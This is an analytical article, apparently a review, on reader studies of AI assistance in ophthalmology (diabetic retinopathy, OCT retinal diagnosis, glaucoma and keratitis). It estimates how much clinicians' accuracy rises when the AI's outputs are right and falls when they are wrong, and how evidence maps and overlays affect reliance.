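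However, on 6,956 test photographs, the sparse BagNet detected 70.9% of eyes with any DR, compared with 76.5% for the standard network, a difference of about 100 missed photographs. Its specificity was slightly better, at 97.7% compared with 96.7%. A programme that chose the more transparent model would expose its readers to more misses. Newer designs may reduce this loss of sensitivity. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *SoftCAM*, adapted standard networks to produce similar evidence maps and report that the networks kept their accuracy on three sets of medical images.

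### Sixty photographs per task

The six ophthalmologists had 4 to 17 years of clinical experience. They labeled each photograph "DR" or "no DR" and had to count even mild disease as DR. This is harder than deciding whether to refer a patient, although missing a mild case also matters less.

Each task had 60 photographs: 20 with no DR, 20 with mild DR and 20 with moderate DR. The model was wrong on five in each group, giving five false alarms and ten misses, with five of the misses in eyes with moderate DR. Readers saw only the photograph in the first task. In another they also saw the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and in a third they saw the boxes as well. The software recorded how long each decision took, and readers rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They never saw the reference grades, so they could not learn from feedback how often the model was wrong.

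The selection greatly oversampled false alarms but not misses. On the full test set, the model wrongly flagged 2.3% of healthy eyes, compared with 25% in the reader study, and missed 29% of eyes with DR, slightly more than the 25% in the reader study. The full set also included severe and proliferative disease, which is usually easier to detect, so the model's miss rate for mild disease was probably higher still. In ordinary use, about four in five of this model's errors would be misses.

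### Higher accuracy, and faster reading with boxes

Six readers each assessed 60 photographs per condition, giving 360 answers in each. They were right 220 times without the AI, 273 times when they saw its answer and confidence, and 283 times when they also saw the boxes. Djoumessi and colleagues report accuracy for healthy and mildly affected eyes, and the figures for moderate DR can be calculated from the totals.

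| | No AI | Answer and confidence | Answer, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| No DR | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild DR | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate DR | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Readers improved most on healthy eyes. Without help, they reported disease in 43% of them, perhaps because they were searching for single red dots and a quarter of these eyes were ones the model had also misclassified. When readers saw the model's answer and confidence, that fell to 16%. In moderate disease, where readers already did well, neither form of assistance made a significant difference.

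Boxes appeared to help most in mild disease. Accuracy there was 25 percentage points higher when readers had the AI's answer, its confidence and the boxes than when they read alone (P = 0.0003). Accuracy was 61.7% with only the answer and confidence and 73.3% with the boxes added, but chance could explain that difference (P = 0.13). The evidence that boxes save time is stronger. Readers were about a quarter faster with the boxes than with only the answer and confidence (P < 0.0001), which saved no time by themselves. Readers' confidence in their own decisions hardly changed between conditions.

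Across the 40 diseased photographs, readers detected 63% of cases alone, 72% with the model's answer and confidence, and 77% with boxes as well. Sensitivity rose even though the model missed ten of the 40. A reader who always copied the model would have scored 75% on every grade. Assisted readers beat that score on healthy eyes and moderate disease, so they must have sometimes overruled the model.

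The totals set a minimum for how often they did so. The model was right on 15 healthy eyes, so the six readers could give at most 90 correct answers on those eyes. When readers saw its answer and confidence, they gave 101 correct answers on healthy eyes, so at least 11 of their 30 answers on false alarms were correct. When they also saw boxes, the minimum was eight of 30. The true numbers are probably higher, because readers probably made some mistakes when the model was right.

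### What 90 answers can show about harm

On the photographs the model got wrong, ophthalmologists' accuracy with the model's answer and confidence did not differ significantly from their unassisted accuracy (P = 0.32), and neither did their accuracy with boxes (P = 0.50). Djoumessi and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in other fields of medicine, in which AI errors made clinicians less accurate. They conclude that their model's errors "did not negatively affect decision-making by ophthalmologists".

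Readers working alone were also less accurate on the photographs that the model got wrong than on those it got right, so part of the same gap among assisted readers reflects the photographs' difficulty. The researchers were therefore right to compare assisted with unassisted reading of the photographs the model got wrong, instead of relying on that gap.

The weakness is in the numbers. Fifteen wrong outputs and six readers give 90 answers per condition. If readers are right about half the time, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two conditions is

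1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 90) = 0.146,

or about 15 percentage points either way. A study that observed no difference at all could not rule out a loss of nearly 15 points. The same formula gives the margin for other numbers of wrong outputs, again with six readers and accuracy near 50%.

| Wrong outputs | Answers per condition | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the false alarms in this study) | 30 | 25 points |
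| 10 (the misses in this study) | 60 | 18 points |
| 15 (all wrong outputs in this study) | 90 | 15 points |
| 32 | 192 | 10 points |
| 128 | 768 | 5 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. A study with six readers would need 128 wrong outputs to measure the loss to within 5 points, more than eight times as many as this one had. Djoumessi and colleagues did not formally calculate how many readers and photographs they needed. They also do not report false alarms and misses separately, and the table shows why separate results would have been largely inconclusive.

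The same problem occurs outside eye care. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when they could not. This 16-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

The P-values in the DR study also indicate roughly how large the observed differences were. After allowing for the study's correction for three comparisons, a P-value of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, and 0.50 to about 1.1. One standard error is about 7.5 points here, so accuracy on wrong outputs differed from unassisted accuracy by roughly 10 points when readers saw the answer and confidence, and by roughly 8 when they also saw boxes. Both differences must have been in the same direction, because accuracy was nearly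 identical in the two assisted conditions (P = 0.95).

The p-values do not show whether accuracy rose or fell. A fall is more plausible, since a wrong label can lead a reader to abandon a right answer. If measured accuracy fell, the best estimate is a loss of about 10 points when readers saw the AI's answer and confidence, with a 95% range from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 5. If measured accuracy instead rose by 10 points, a true loss of more than 5 points would be unlikely. A study of this size would miss a true 10-point loss more than four times in five, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that the errors did no harm.

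All these calculations, like the study's published confidence intervals, treat the 90 answers as independent. But each photograph received six answers, and each reader gave 15. If the photographs differed between tasks and answers to the same photograph had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 23 points instead of 15. If the readers graded the same photographs in every task, differences in difficulty would largely cancel out and the margin could be narrower. It is unclear from the study's description whether the tasks used the same photographs.

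### A large net gain despite a possible loss

The case for assistance in this study doesn't depend on errors being harmless. With the answer and confidence, accuracy rose by 14.7 points when a quarter of the outputs were wrong. In the net-effect formula, this means that

0.75G − 0.25L = 14.7,

where G is the gain on right outputs and L the loss on wrong ones. If L was 10 points, G was about 23, and assistance would break even only when the model was wrong on about 70% of photographs. With a loss of 25 points, G would have been about 28 and the break-even error rate about 53%. The model's error rate on the full test set was 9.4%, far below either figure.

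The gain was so large partly because the readers were right on only 61% of photographs without help. Readers who are more accurate on their own have less to gain from correct outputs and more right answers to lose to wrong ones, so their break-even rate could be much lower. Even when average accuracy rises, a patient can be harmed if the model misses their disease and the reader, who would have found it alone, then misses it too.

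### How the setting may have affected reliance

Three of the six readers had co-written the study, so half of the answers came from people with a stake in the model. The same three had outlined the lesions in the 65 photographs for the test of the boxes. They knew how the model worked and may have known that the researchers had deliberately included errors. Either kind of knowledge would make them more alert to a wrong output than a doctor using the system for the first time.

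Before the task with boxes, the researchers also warned readers that some boxes might contain healthy regions, because the algorithm drew boxes on healthy eyes that it had wrongly classified as DR. This is sensible advice, but it describes the kind of false alarm that the study included, and readers without such a warning might accept more of them. Because the warning came only with the boxes, a comparison with the answer-and-confidence condition measures the combined effect of the boxes and the warning.

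The researchers do not say whether they varied the order of the tasks between readers or left a few weeks between tasks. If everyone did the task with boxes last, practice could explain some of the improvement in speed and accuracy. Practice probably does not explain all of the time saved, because readers were no faster in the second task than in the first.

Two thirds of the photographs showed DR, compared with 27% of those in the collection they came from. A reader who sees signs of disease in photograph after photograph has reason to question the answer "no DR". In a screening clinic, most eyes are healthy and that answer is usually right, so readers may check it less carefully. The study may therefore understate how often readers in practice would accept a wrong "no DR", which would be this model's most common error there.

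The time saved by the boxes could also be a risk. Even when the model was wrong, readers decided faster with boxes than with the answer and confidence alone (P = 0.003). Djoumessi and colleagues describe this as a slightly positive effect, which it was if readers were quickly dismissing boxes that marked nothing important. But readers may instead have spent less time on the retina outside the boxes, where the lesions that the model missed would be. Eye tracking could distinguish these explanations.

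Research on other medical images is another reason not to assume that boxes protect readers from errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several ways of explaining an AI diagnosis. The physicians rated a box combined with a written report as the easiest to understand and the most complete, yet across all the explanation methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Trusting a false diagnosis in a survey is not the same as a measured loss of accuracy, but the result suggests that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them recognise a wrong answer.

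Comparing many kinds of display with enough wrong outputs would take a lot of clinicians' time. *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs* (2025) replaced the clinicians with language models that can process images. The models assessed photographs for DR after receiving correct or incorrect predictions, along with a stated accuracy that the researchers varied. Such simulations can cover many combinations and could help researchers decide which displays to test on people. They cannot supply the missing estimate of L, because a language model may accept a wrong label more or less often than an ophthalmologist does.

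## Oversampled errors: optometrists reading retinal scans and glaucoma records

The ophthalmologists who worked with Djoumessi's model became more accurate even though it was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, but optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London became less accurate with a different system that was wrong about as often. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, asked the optometrists to diagnose retinal disease from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. The optometrists gave the reference diagnosis in 81% of answers without the AI, 75% when they saw its diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw a segmentation overlay. The AI's wrong diagnoses probably explain the drop from 81% to 75%, but the drop from 75% to 68% occurred entirely on scans that the AI had diagnosed correctly.

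### Thirty patients in three formats

Thirty optometrists who had never used the system each assessed the same 30 patients. For each patient, they saw the age, sex and visual acuity, a fundus photograph, and an OCT scan of 128 slices, which they could scroll through as they would in a clinic. They then chose the most probable diagnosis from ten options and made a referral decision. The reference standard was an ophthalmologist's diagnosis from an in-person examination.

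The optometrists assessed ten patients with no AI output, ten with a bar chart of the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and referral decision, and ten with both the bar chart and an overlay that coloured in features such as fluid on every slice. The researchers matched the three sets of patients for diagnosis and difficulty, and three groups of ten optometrists worked through the formats in different orders. Varying the order was a useful precaution because the optometrists were less accurate on the last ten patients they saw than on the first ten.

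The optometrists did the work online and unpaid in July and August 2021, according to the dataset record, *Quantitative data analysed for the paper titled* (Carmichael, Blandford and colleagues, 2024). The fastest took 16 minutes and the slowest about three hours. Carmichael and colleagues did not analyse reading speed because they suspected that some optometrists were doing other things at the same time.

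The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the AI's output was wrong or ambiguous. They report that 20% of the outputs disagreed with the reference standard, 40% were ambiguous because more than one diagnosis had a high probability, and 40% were clear and correct. Yet their results count 90 of the 300 answers in each AI format (30%) as responses to a wrong diagnosis, which would mean three patients in ten instead of two. Perhaps one ambiguous output per format gave its highest probability to a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers counted it as ambiguous when selecting patients but as wrong when analysing the answers. The optometrists learned nothing about the AI's accuracy until the study was over.

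### A diagnosis based on a coloured map

DeepMind and Moorfields developed the AI together. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a two-stage system. A segmentation network first labels every point in the scan as one of 15 types, including healthy tissues, signs of disease and image artefacts. A classification network then works out the diagnosis and the urgency of referral from the labelled map alone.

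The system rarely made mistakes in ordinary use. It gave the wrong referral suggestion for 55 of 997 patients (5.5%). The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they used only the scan. These figures measure referral errors rather than diagnostic errors, but Carmichael and colleagues confirm that wrong diagnoses were also much less common in practice than in their experiment.

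De Fauw and colleagues expected the map to help clinicians by letting them inspect what the system had found in the scan. They thought this would be particularly useful in difficult cases such as advanced geographic atrophy, a late form of macular degeneration in which patches of the retina die. If a poor image led to an obviously faulty map, a clinician could also disregard the diagnosis based on it. The Moorfields experiment did not test this second benefit because the researchers drew their patients from a collection that excluded poor-quality scans.

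Some parts of a scan have more than one plausible interpretation. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained several copies of the segmentation network and proposed showing each copy's map in turn, so that clinicians could see where the maps differed. Carmichael and colleagues instead displayed an average of five maps, following a mock-up from the earlier work. They acknowledge that nobody had shown this to be the best display. An average can hide that only some of the networks marked a spot as fluid.

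### Fewer correct diagnoses with assistance

Carmichael and colleagues split the assisted answers by whether the AI's diagnosis matched the reference standard. They did not publish the same split for unassisted answers.

| Correct answers | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| AI diagnosis right | Not reported | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
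| AI diagnosis wrong | Not reported | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The evidence that the AI's diagnosis alone reduced accuracy is weak. The difference between 242 and 224 correct answers was only just significant (P = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded three patients with an epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue on the surface of the retina. The evidence for the fall to 204 with the overlay was much stronger (P < 0.001).

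When the optometrists saw a wrong AI diagnosis without an overlay, they made 65 errors in 90 answers, and 58 of these matched the AI's diagnosis. With the overlay, they made 60 errors, and 53 matched. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about seven errors in each format would have matched. But a scan that the AI misdiagnoses may well mislead an optometrist in the same way, so the optometrists would probably have made some of the 58 errors without the AI.

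When the AI gave optometrists only a diagnosis, the gap between cases it got right and cases it got wrong was 67 percentage points. Some of that gap must reflect how hard the cases were, since the researchers selected many patients whose scans were ambiguous even to a specialist.

### Limits on the size of the loss

The loss on wrong outputs, L, depends on how many of the 90 matched answers the optometrists would have got right alone. The published totals do not give this number, but they set a minimum for it. Unassisted readers made 58 errors across their ten patients. Even if all of those errors were on the three patients matched to the AI's wrong diagnoses, the readers would have got 90 − 58 = 32 answers right there. When shown the AI's wrong diagnoses, they got 25 right. The loss is therefore at least seven answers in 90, or about 8 percentage points, if the sets were equally difficult.

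This minimum requires unassisted readers to have made no mistakes at all on the other seven patients. Let U be the number of correct unassisted answers on those seven, out of a possible 210. The readers then had 242 − U correct answers on the three difficult patients, so the loss with the diagnosis alone is

L = (242 − U − 25) / 90 = (217 − U) / 90.

Each correct answer subtracted from the easier patients must be added to the difficult ones, which increases the loss. The table shows three possibilities.

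| Assumption about unassisted readers | Correct where AI was right (of 210) | Correct where AI was wrong (of 90) | Loss with diagnosis alone | Loss with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors where the AI was right | 210 | 32 | 8 points | 2 points |
| As accurate there as readers who saw the AI's diagnosis | 199 | 43 | 20 points | 14 points |
| Equally accurate on both groups of patients | 169 | 73 | 53 points | 48 points |

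The first row is arithmetically possible but unlikely, because it implies that optometrists who made no mistakes on their own made 11 once they saw a correct diagnosis. If correct diagnoses did no harm on average, U was no higher than 199 and the loss was at least 20 points. The third row is also unlikely, because patients whom the AI misdiagnosed were probably harder for people to diagnose as well. The true loss with the diagnosis alone may therefore be between 20 and 53 points, but the data are not enough to narrow that range.

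That range is wide enough to change whether AI assistance would be expected to raise or lower accuracy in ordinary use. The second and third rows both fit the observed fall of six points when 30% of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. In the second row, correct diagnoses don't improve accuracy, so assistance can only reduce it. If the AI were wrong about 5% of patients, accuracy would fall by one point. In the third row, correct diagnoses raise accuracy by about 14 points, and assistance breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of patients. At an error rate of 5%, accuracy would rise by about 11 points.

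A clinic would also see fewer ambiguous scans than the experiment contained. Optometrists would probably get most of the easy scans right without AI, so correct AI diagnoses would have less room to improve their accuracy.

### Overlays that mislead when the diagnosis is right

The overlay unexpectedly reduced the number of correct answers optometrists gave when the AI's diagnosis was right, from 199 to 174. When the diagnosis was wrong, they gave 30 correct answers with the overlay and 25 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

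Carmichael and colleagues described two sets of matched patients whose results differed most between formats. In the first set, the reference standard and the AI's diagnosis were both "normal". Of the 30 optometrists, 28 agreed when they saw no AI output, 29 when they saw the diagnosis alone, and 23 when they saw the matched scan with an overlay. The other seven diagnosed an epiretinal membrane, probably because the overlay had marked small areas of one in dark blue. Very similar bright areas were visible on the scan shown without an overlay, but almost nobody took them for disease. Whether a trace of membrane should count as normal is debatable.

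The second set had more serious implications. These patients had dry age-related macular degeneration with geographic atrophy, and the AI's diagnosis was correct. Twenty-nine optometrists recognised the disease without AI output, and 29 did with the diagnosis alone. With the overlay, 19 gave the right answer and 11 diagnosed wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels grow beneath the retina and leak. The overlay marked possible pockets of fluid above the dead tissue in light blue, and fluid is a common sign of the wet form. Again, the matched scan without an overlay had similar small dark spaces.

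Wet macular degeneration is an urgent referral at Moorfields because vision can deteriorate quickly without treatment. In a clinic, eleven optometrists would therefore have given a patient with dry disease a diagnosis that normally calls for urgent care. The patient also had advanced geographic atrophy, the condition in which De Fauw and colleagues expected the map to be most useful.

The two sets account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost with the overlay, six on the normal scans and ten on those with dry macular degeneration. The other five sets account for the remaining nine. Most of the measured harm therefore came from two patients, and a different selection of scans could have produced a much smaller effect or a larger one.

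The system could colour in disease on the overlay and still correctly rule it out in the bar chart because its two networks had learned from different kinds of labels. People had marked features on thousands of OCT slices to train the segmentation network, and their rules required them to mark any trace of a membrane, however harmless. The classification network learned from clinical diagnoses, so it could learn that a small patch labelled "membrane" often appears in an eye that a doctor would call normal.

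The classification network calculated its diagnosis, such as "normal" or "dry macular degeneration", from input that included the coloured patch, although the patch may have had almost no influence on the result. An optometrist who saw both the patch and the diagnosis had no way to tell that the network had already used the patch, and might naturally have treated it as additional evidence.

Unlike the sparse BagNet's patch scores, a segmentation map does not show how much each feature counted towards the diagnosis. A large coloured area might hardly affect the classification network, while a small one in an important place might decide the result.

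The harm resembles the overcalling with heatmaps in Google's experiment, but the segmentation overlay may be more persuasive because each colour has a specific medical meaning. A heatmap marks a spot as influential, and the reader must still decide what the spot contains. If an overlay wrongly labels that spot "intraretinal fluid", a trained optometrist can reason soundly from the label to a wrong diagnosis.

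As with Google's heatmaps, the harm appears as a reduction in G, the gain on right outputs. If unassisted optometrists had 199 of the 210 answers right, G was zero with the diagnosis alone and about −12 points with the overlay. Improving the AI's diagnoses would not prevent that loss, since they were already correct on these scans. Hiding trace findings that did not affect the diagnosis might help, but it could also hide early disease that the classification network had wrongly dismissed. The optometrists reported trusting the AI more with the overlay than without it, so asking which display they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

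### What matching can and cannot control

The comparison between formats depends on how well the researchers matched the patients. Each patient appeared in only one format, so the 30 optometrists never read the same scan both with and without the AI. A medical retina specialist confirmed the matches, but Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that no two patients are identical. In the macular degeneration set, for example, a nearby detachment beneath the retina was more marked on the scan without an overlay.

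Recruiting more optometrists would not solve this problem. Suppose that the unassisted difficulty of two matched patients typically differs by 15 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the AI. Over k matched pairs, the standard error from imperfect matching is

15 / √k.

With three pairs, the standard error is 8.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 17 points either way, which is wider than the minimum loss of 8 points. With seven pairs, the margin is about 11 points, nearly as large as the overlay's 12-point effect on correctly diagnosed scans. The 15-point figure is invented, but the example shows why 90 or 210 answers provide less information than their number suggests.

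The published P-values do not include this uncertainty. They come from comparing individual optometrists' scores, so they indicate whether other optometrists reading the same 30 scans would probably show the same pattern, but they provide little evidence about how the results would change with other scans.

The researchers could have avoided much of the problem by rotating patients through the formats. For each scan, ten optometrists would have seen no AI output, ten the diagnosis and ten the overlay. Every format would then have included the same patients, and each optometrist would still have seen each patient only once. Google's experiment used a similar arrangement, but the Moorfields study varied only the order of the formats.

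Even so, the scans in the two published sets are similar, which makes coincidence a less convincing explanation for those results. Both versions contained the same kind of small bright area or dark space, and optometrists who gave the overlay's interpretation had a coloured label in front of them. The evidence that the overlay had an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of L.

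### Glaucoma referrals with a less accurate AI

In another study, optometrists were more accurate with AI recommendations than without them, although they accepted most of the wrong ones. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists to judge how urgently patients with glaucoma needed to see a specialist. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often without symptoms until the patient has lost much of their vision, and treatment cannot restore that vision.

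The researchers, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, built models that used routine eye-care data to predict whether a patient would need glaucoma surgery. They treated this need as a proxy for high risk. Unlike the presence of fluid on an OCT scan, which an optometrist can check in the image, the need for surgery depends partly on how the disease will develop.

Some of the optometrists' answers were too urgent and others were not urgent enough. Overall, 50.8% of their answers were right without AI assistance and 59.9% were right with it. The AI alone was right on 80% of the patients in the study, about 20 points higher than the optometrists who used it.

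An error rate of one in five was far above the ordinary rate for the Moorfields system, but not for these models. On a separate set of patients, a model whose workings could not be inspected predicted surgery with 77% accuracy, and one designed to be interpretable reached 71%. Optometrists using either model in practice would therefore see wrong recommendations slightly more often than they did in the experiment.

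Each condition contained one wrong recommendation, which implies five patients per condition. Participants accepted the wrong advice in 77%, 92% and 85% of answers under the three forms of assistance. The overall accuracy does not support the explanation that optometrists deferred to the AI almost automatically, although these acceptance rates seem to suggest it.

Let R be the optometrists' accuracy where the AI was right and W their accuracy where it was wrong. If every patient counts equally,

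0.8R + 0.2W = 59.9%.

The optometrists accepted at least 77% of the wrong recommendations under every form of assistance, so W was at most 23%. R is 69% if W was 23%, and 75% if W was zero. When the AI was right, answering correctly meant accepting its recommendation, so the optometrists accepted between 69% and 75% of the right recommendations, compared with at least 77% of the wrong ones.

Optometrists who copied the AI would have accepted nearly all of its advice, right or wrong. These optometrists rejected at least a quarter of the right advice, but they rejected the wrong advice no more often. One plausible reason is that the AI's errors looked reasonable. A patient whose records appear stable may still need surgery later, and both the AI and an optometrist could judge that patient to be at low risk. Many of the optometrists who accepted the wrong recommendation might have given the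 same answer without it.

This affects the estimate of L, the accuracy lost when the AI is wrong. The figures below assume that the optometrists accepted 85% of the wrong recommendations and were right on the other 15%. If they would have been right on 50.8% of those patients without help, as they were across all patients, the wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy by about 36 points. Right recommendations then raised it by about 20 points, and assistance would break even if the AI were wrong on 36% of patients. But if they would have been right on only 15% of those patients without help, the wrong recommendations caused no loss and the right ones raised accuracy by about 11 points. Both cases produce the observed improvement of 9.1 points, so a very high acceptance rate is compatible with a large loss or none.

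The optometrists scored lower than the AI alone because they rejected correct advice, not because they accepted its errors. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 80%. The optometrists lost between 20 and 25 points from that score by rejecting correct advice and regained at most five by rejecting wrong advice. As in Google's experiment, where readers overlooked disease that the model had probably detected, they missed more by not using the AI's correct outputs than by accepting its wrong ones.

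Copying every recommendation would not necessarily be best for patients, because the accuracy figure gives the same weight to an unnecessary urgent appointment and a dangerous delay.

Gomez and colleagues also found that optometrists departed from the AI's recommendations more often when it gave no explanation. If explanations make readers agree more with both right and wrong advice, G and L both rise. An explanation would have to make wrong recommendations easier to recognise to help at any error rate. The acceptance rates of 77% to 92% are little evidence that any of these displays did so.

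The unassisted condition always came first, which also weakens the comparison with assisted answers, because the optometrists had already practised the task when they began working with the AI. Practice could account for part of the 9.1-point improvement. It would also raise accuracy on the wrong recommendations, making the loss look smaller than it was. Fatigue could have the opposite effect, as the lower scores on the last ten patients at Moorfields suggest, though five patients per condition would be less tiring than ten.

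The study had 87 participants, nearly three times as many as the Moorfields experiment, but only one wrong output in each condition. The difference between acceptance rates of 77% and 92% might come from the form of assistance or from how misleading a particular patient's record was. Testing more optometrists would give a more precise estimate of how they respond to that record, but wouldn't show how they would respond to another. A stronger test would give some optometrists the right recommendation and others the wrong one for the same patient.

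## Fabricated errors: glaucoma photographs and corneal infections

Researchers who fabricate an AI's wrong answers can choose how many to include and which images to put them on. Two Japanese teams did this in experiments with ophthalmologists, and both made 30% of the outputs wrong. Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, found that readers were about as accurate on mislabelled photographs as they had been without AI. Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, found that accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. The two teams fabricated very different errors, which may explain much of the difference in their results.

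### Why researchers fabricate errors

Researchers can fabricate errors to avoid the shortage that limited Google's experiment. Kashiwagi and colleagues, for example, had 36 wrong outputs among only 120 photographs. Researchers can also choose the type of error and put wrong labels on images that readers usually get right, so that accuracy has room to fall.

Researchers who fabricate errors can also choose when readers meet the first one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared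 with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These gaps don't measure accuracy lost relative to reading without AI, but they are large enough to show why researchers worry about a system that has earned its users' trust.

This control makes the errors less realistic. Researchers choose where fabricated errors occur, whereas a real system's errors tend to cluster, for instance on blurred photographs or rare diseases. A wrong label on a carefully chosen borderline case may be harder to reject than a real error. A fabricated output may also lack the uncertainty that real systems often show when they are wrong.

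### A fictitious AI for grading glaucoma

Kashiwagi and colleagues asked 45 ophthalmologists, some still in training, to grade 120 fundus photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. There were 30 photographs at each level. The reference standard came from a visual field test, which measures how well a person detects faint lights in different parts of their view. An eye with glaucoma counted as mild if its average sensitivity was less than 6 decibels below normal, moderate if it was 6 to 12 below, and severe if it was more than 12 below.

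Readers first graded all the photographs without help, with up to 30 seconds for each. At least a week later, they graded the same photographs in a new random order, with a label from a fictitious AI on the screen. The researchers told them the system was highly accurate, but it was wrong on 30% of the photographs at every level.

| True severity | Wrong labels shown |
|---|---|
| No glaucoma | 30% shown as mild |
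| Mild | 15% shown as no glaucoma, 15% as moderate |
| Moderate | 15% shown as mild, 15% as severe |
| Severe | 30% shown as moderate |

With 30 photographs at each level, this makes 36 wrong labels. Nine were false alarms, and 22 or 23 gave the wrong severity for an eye with glaucoma. The other four or five were misses, in which the fictitious AI called an eye with mild glaucoma healthy.

Kashiwagi and colleagues were concerned that an ophthalmologist might overlook glaucoma because an AI had missed it, and that the delay would allow irreversible damage. Their experiment barely tested this. It included few photographs in which the AI missed glaucoma, and those showed mild glaucoma, which readers are most likely to overlook by themselves, so the AI had limited room to do harm. The study doesn't show whether a wrong "no glaucoma" could lead an ophthalmologist to miss advanced disease they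 would otherwise have diagnosed.

Every wrong label was also one step from the right one. A photograph shows the optic nerve but not the visual field, so two eyes on either side of the 6-decibel line may look almost the same. Readers would often have had no visible reason to reject the wrong label. A real system's errors would also be less evenly spread. Google's model for diabetic retinopathy (DR), for example, mostly erred by grading too severely.

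### A 16-point gap with almost no measured loss

Average accuracy rose from 48.4% in the first round to 59.6% with the fictitious AI (P < 0.001). In the second round, readers were right on 63.9% of correctly labelled photographs and 47.9% of mislabelled ones (P < 0.0001). Kashiwagi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the AI influenced ophthalmologists' judgements. However, accuracy on the mislabelled photographs did not differ significantly from accuracy in the first round, so the 16-point gap does not measure how much wrong labels reduced accuracy.

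If the mislabelled photographs were as difficult as the rest, readers would have scored 48.4% on both groups without help. On that assumption, the right labels raised accuracy by 63.9 − 48.4 = 15.5 points and the wrong labels lowered it by 48.4 − 47.9 = 0.5 points, so nearly all of the 16-point gap came from the benefit of the right labels. Someone who saw only the 63.9% and the 47.9% could easily have concluded that the wrong labels caused most of the gap.

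The fixed order of the rounds makes this less certain. Everyone read without AI first, so any improvement from practice or from remembering the photographs counts in the AI's favour. If practice alone would have raised accuracy by *t* points in the second round, then

L = (48.4 + t) − 47.9 = 0.5 + t

G = 63.9 − (48.4 + t) = 15.5 − t.

A practice effect makes the gain smaller and the loss larger by the same amount, so the two still add up to 16 points. If the effect was 5 points, the right labels added 10.5 points and the wrong ones took away 5.5. The break-even error rate would then fall from 97% to 66%.

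Kashiwagi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a learning effect. Seventy per cent of the AI's labels were right, so readers could have learned from them what moderate or severe visual field loss usually looks like in a photograph, and used that knowledge to judge the mislabelled photographs.

The study collected 1,620 answers on wrong outputs, from 45 readers who each viewed 36 photographs, compared with 90 in the DR experiment by Djoumessi and colleagues. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for a difference between the rounds would be about 3.4 points either way. The real margin must be wider because answers about the same photograph are not independent. Still, a very large average loss is unlikely unless practice had a large effect.

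Readers may have followed the wrong labels even though the net loss was small. More than half of their first-round answers were wrong, so a second look could correct many errors. Some readers may have abandoned right answers to follow the AI while others corrected mistakes, and these changes would cancel out in the average. A wrong label could even have helped. If a reader had called a severe case healthy, the label "moderate" would have alerted them to the disease.

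Readers spent an average of 9.3 seconds on photographs with wrong labels and 8.5 seconds on those with correct labels, possibly because they noticed a conflict between the wrong label and the image. The 30-second limit probably did not rush most of them, but a clinician would normally also have eye pressure readings, a visual field test and the patient's history to compare with the AI's answer.

Accuracy improved significantly for every level of glaucoma but not for healthy eyes, where all the wrong labels were false alarms. Without help, readers were already most accurate on healthy eyes, so correct labels could help least there. Most eyes in a screening programme are healthy, so the average improvement would probably be much smaller than 11 points. Trainees' answers also depended more on the AI than experts' answers did, a difference that the pooled results don't show.

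### Altered diagnoses for corneal disease

Maehara and colleagues studied keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Bacteria, fungi and a microscopic amoeba called *Acanthamoeba* can cause keratitis by infecting the cornea. In immunological keratitis, the body's own immune response damages the cornea. Steroid drops calm that response, but in an infected eye they can weaken the body's defences and let the infection spread. A doctor who mistakes an infection for immunological keratitis may therefore prescribe a drug that makes it worse, while the opposite mistake can leave a patient without the steroids they need.

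The experiment used CorneAI, a real system that the same group had trained on 5,270 photographs taken through a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the front of the eye. CorneAI assigns a likelihood to each of nine conditions, including both kinds of keratitis. The researchers selected 60 photographs on which three corneal specialists agreed, ten for each of six diseases, three infectious and three immunological. CorneAI classified all 60 correctly.

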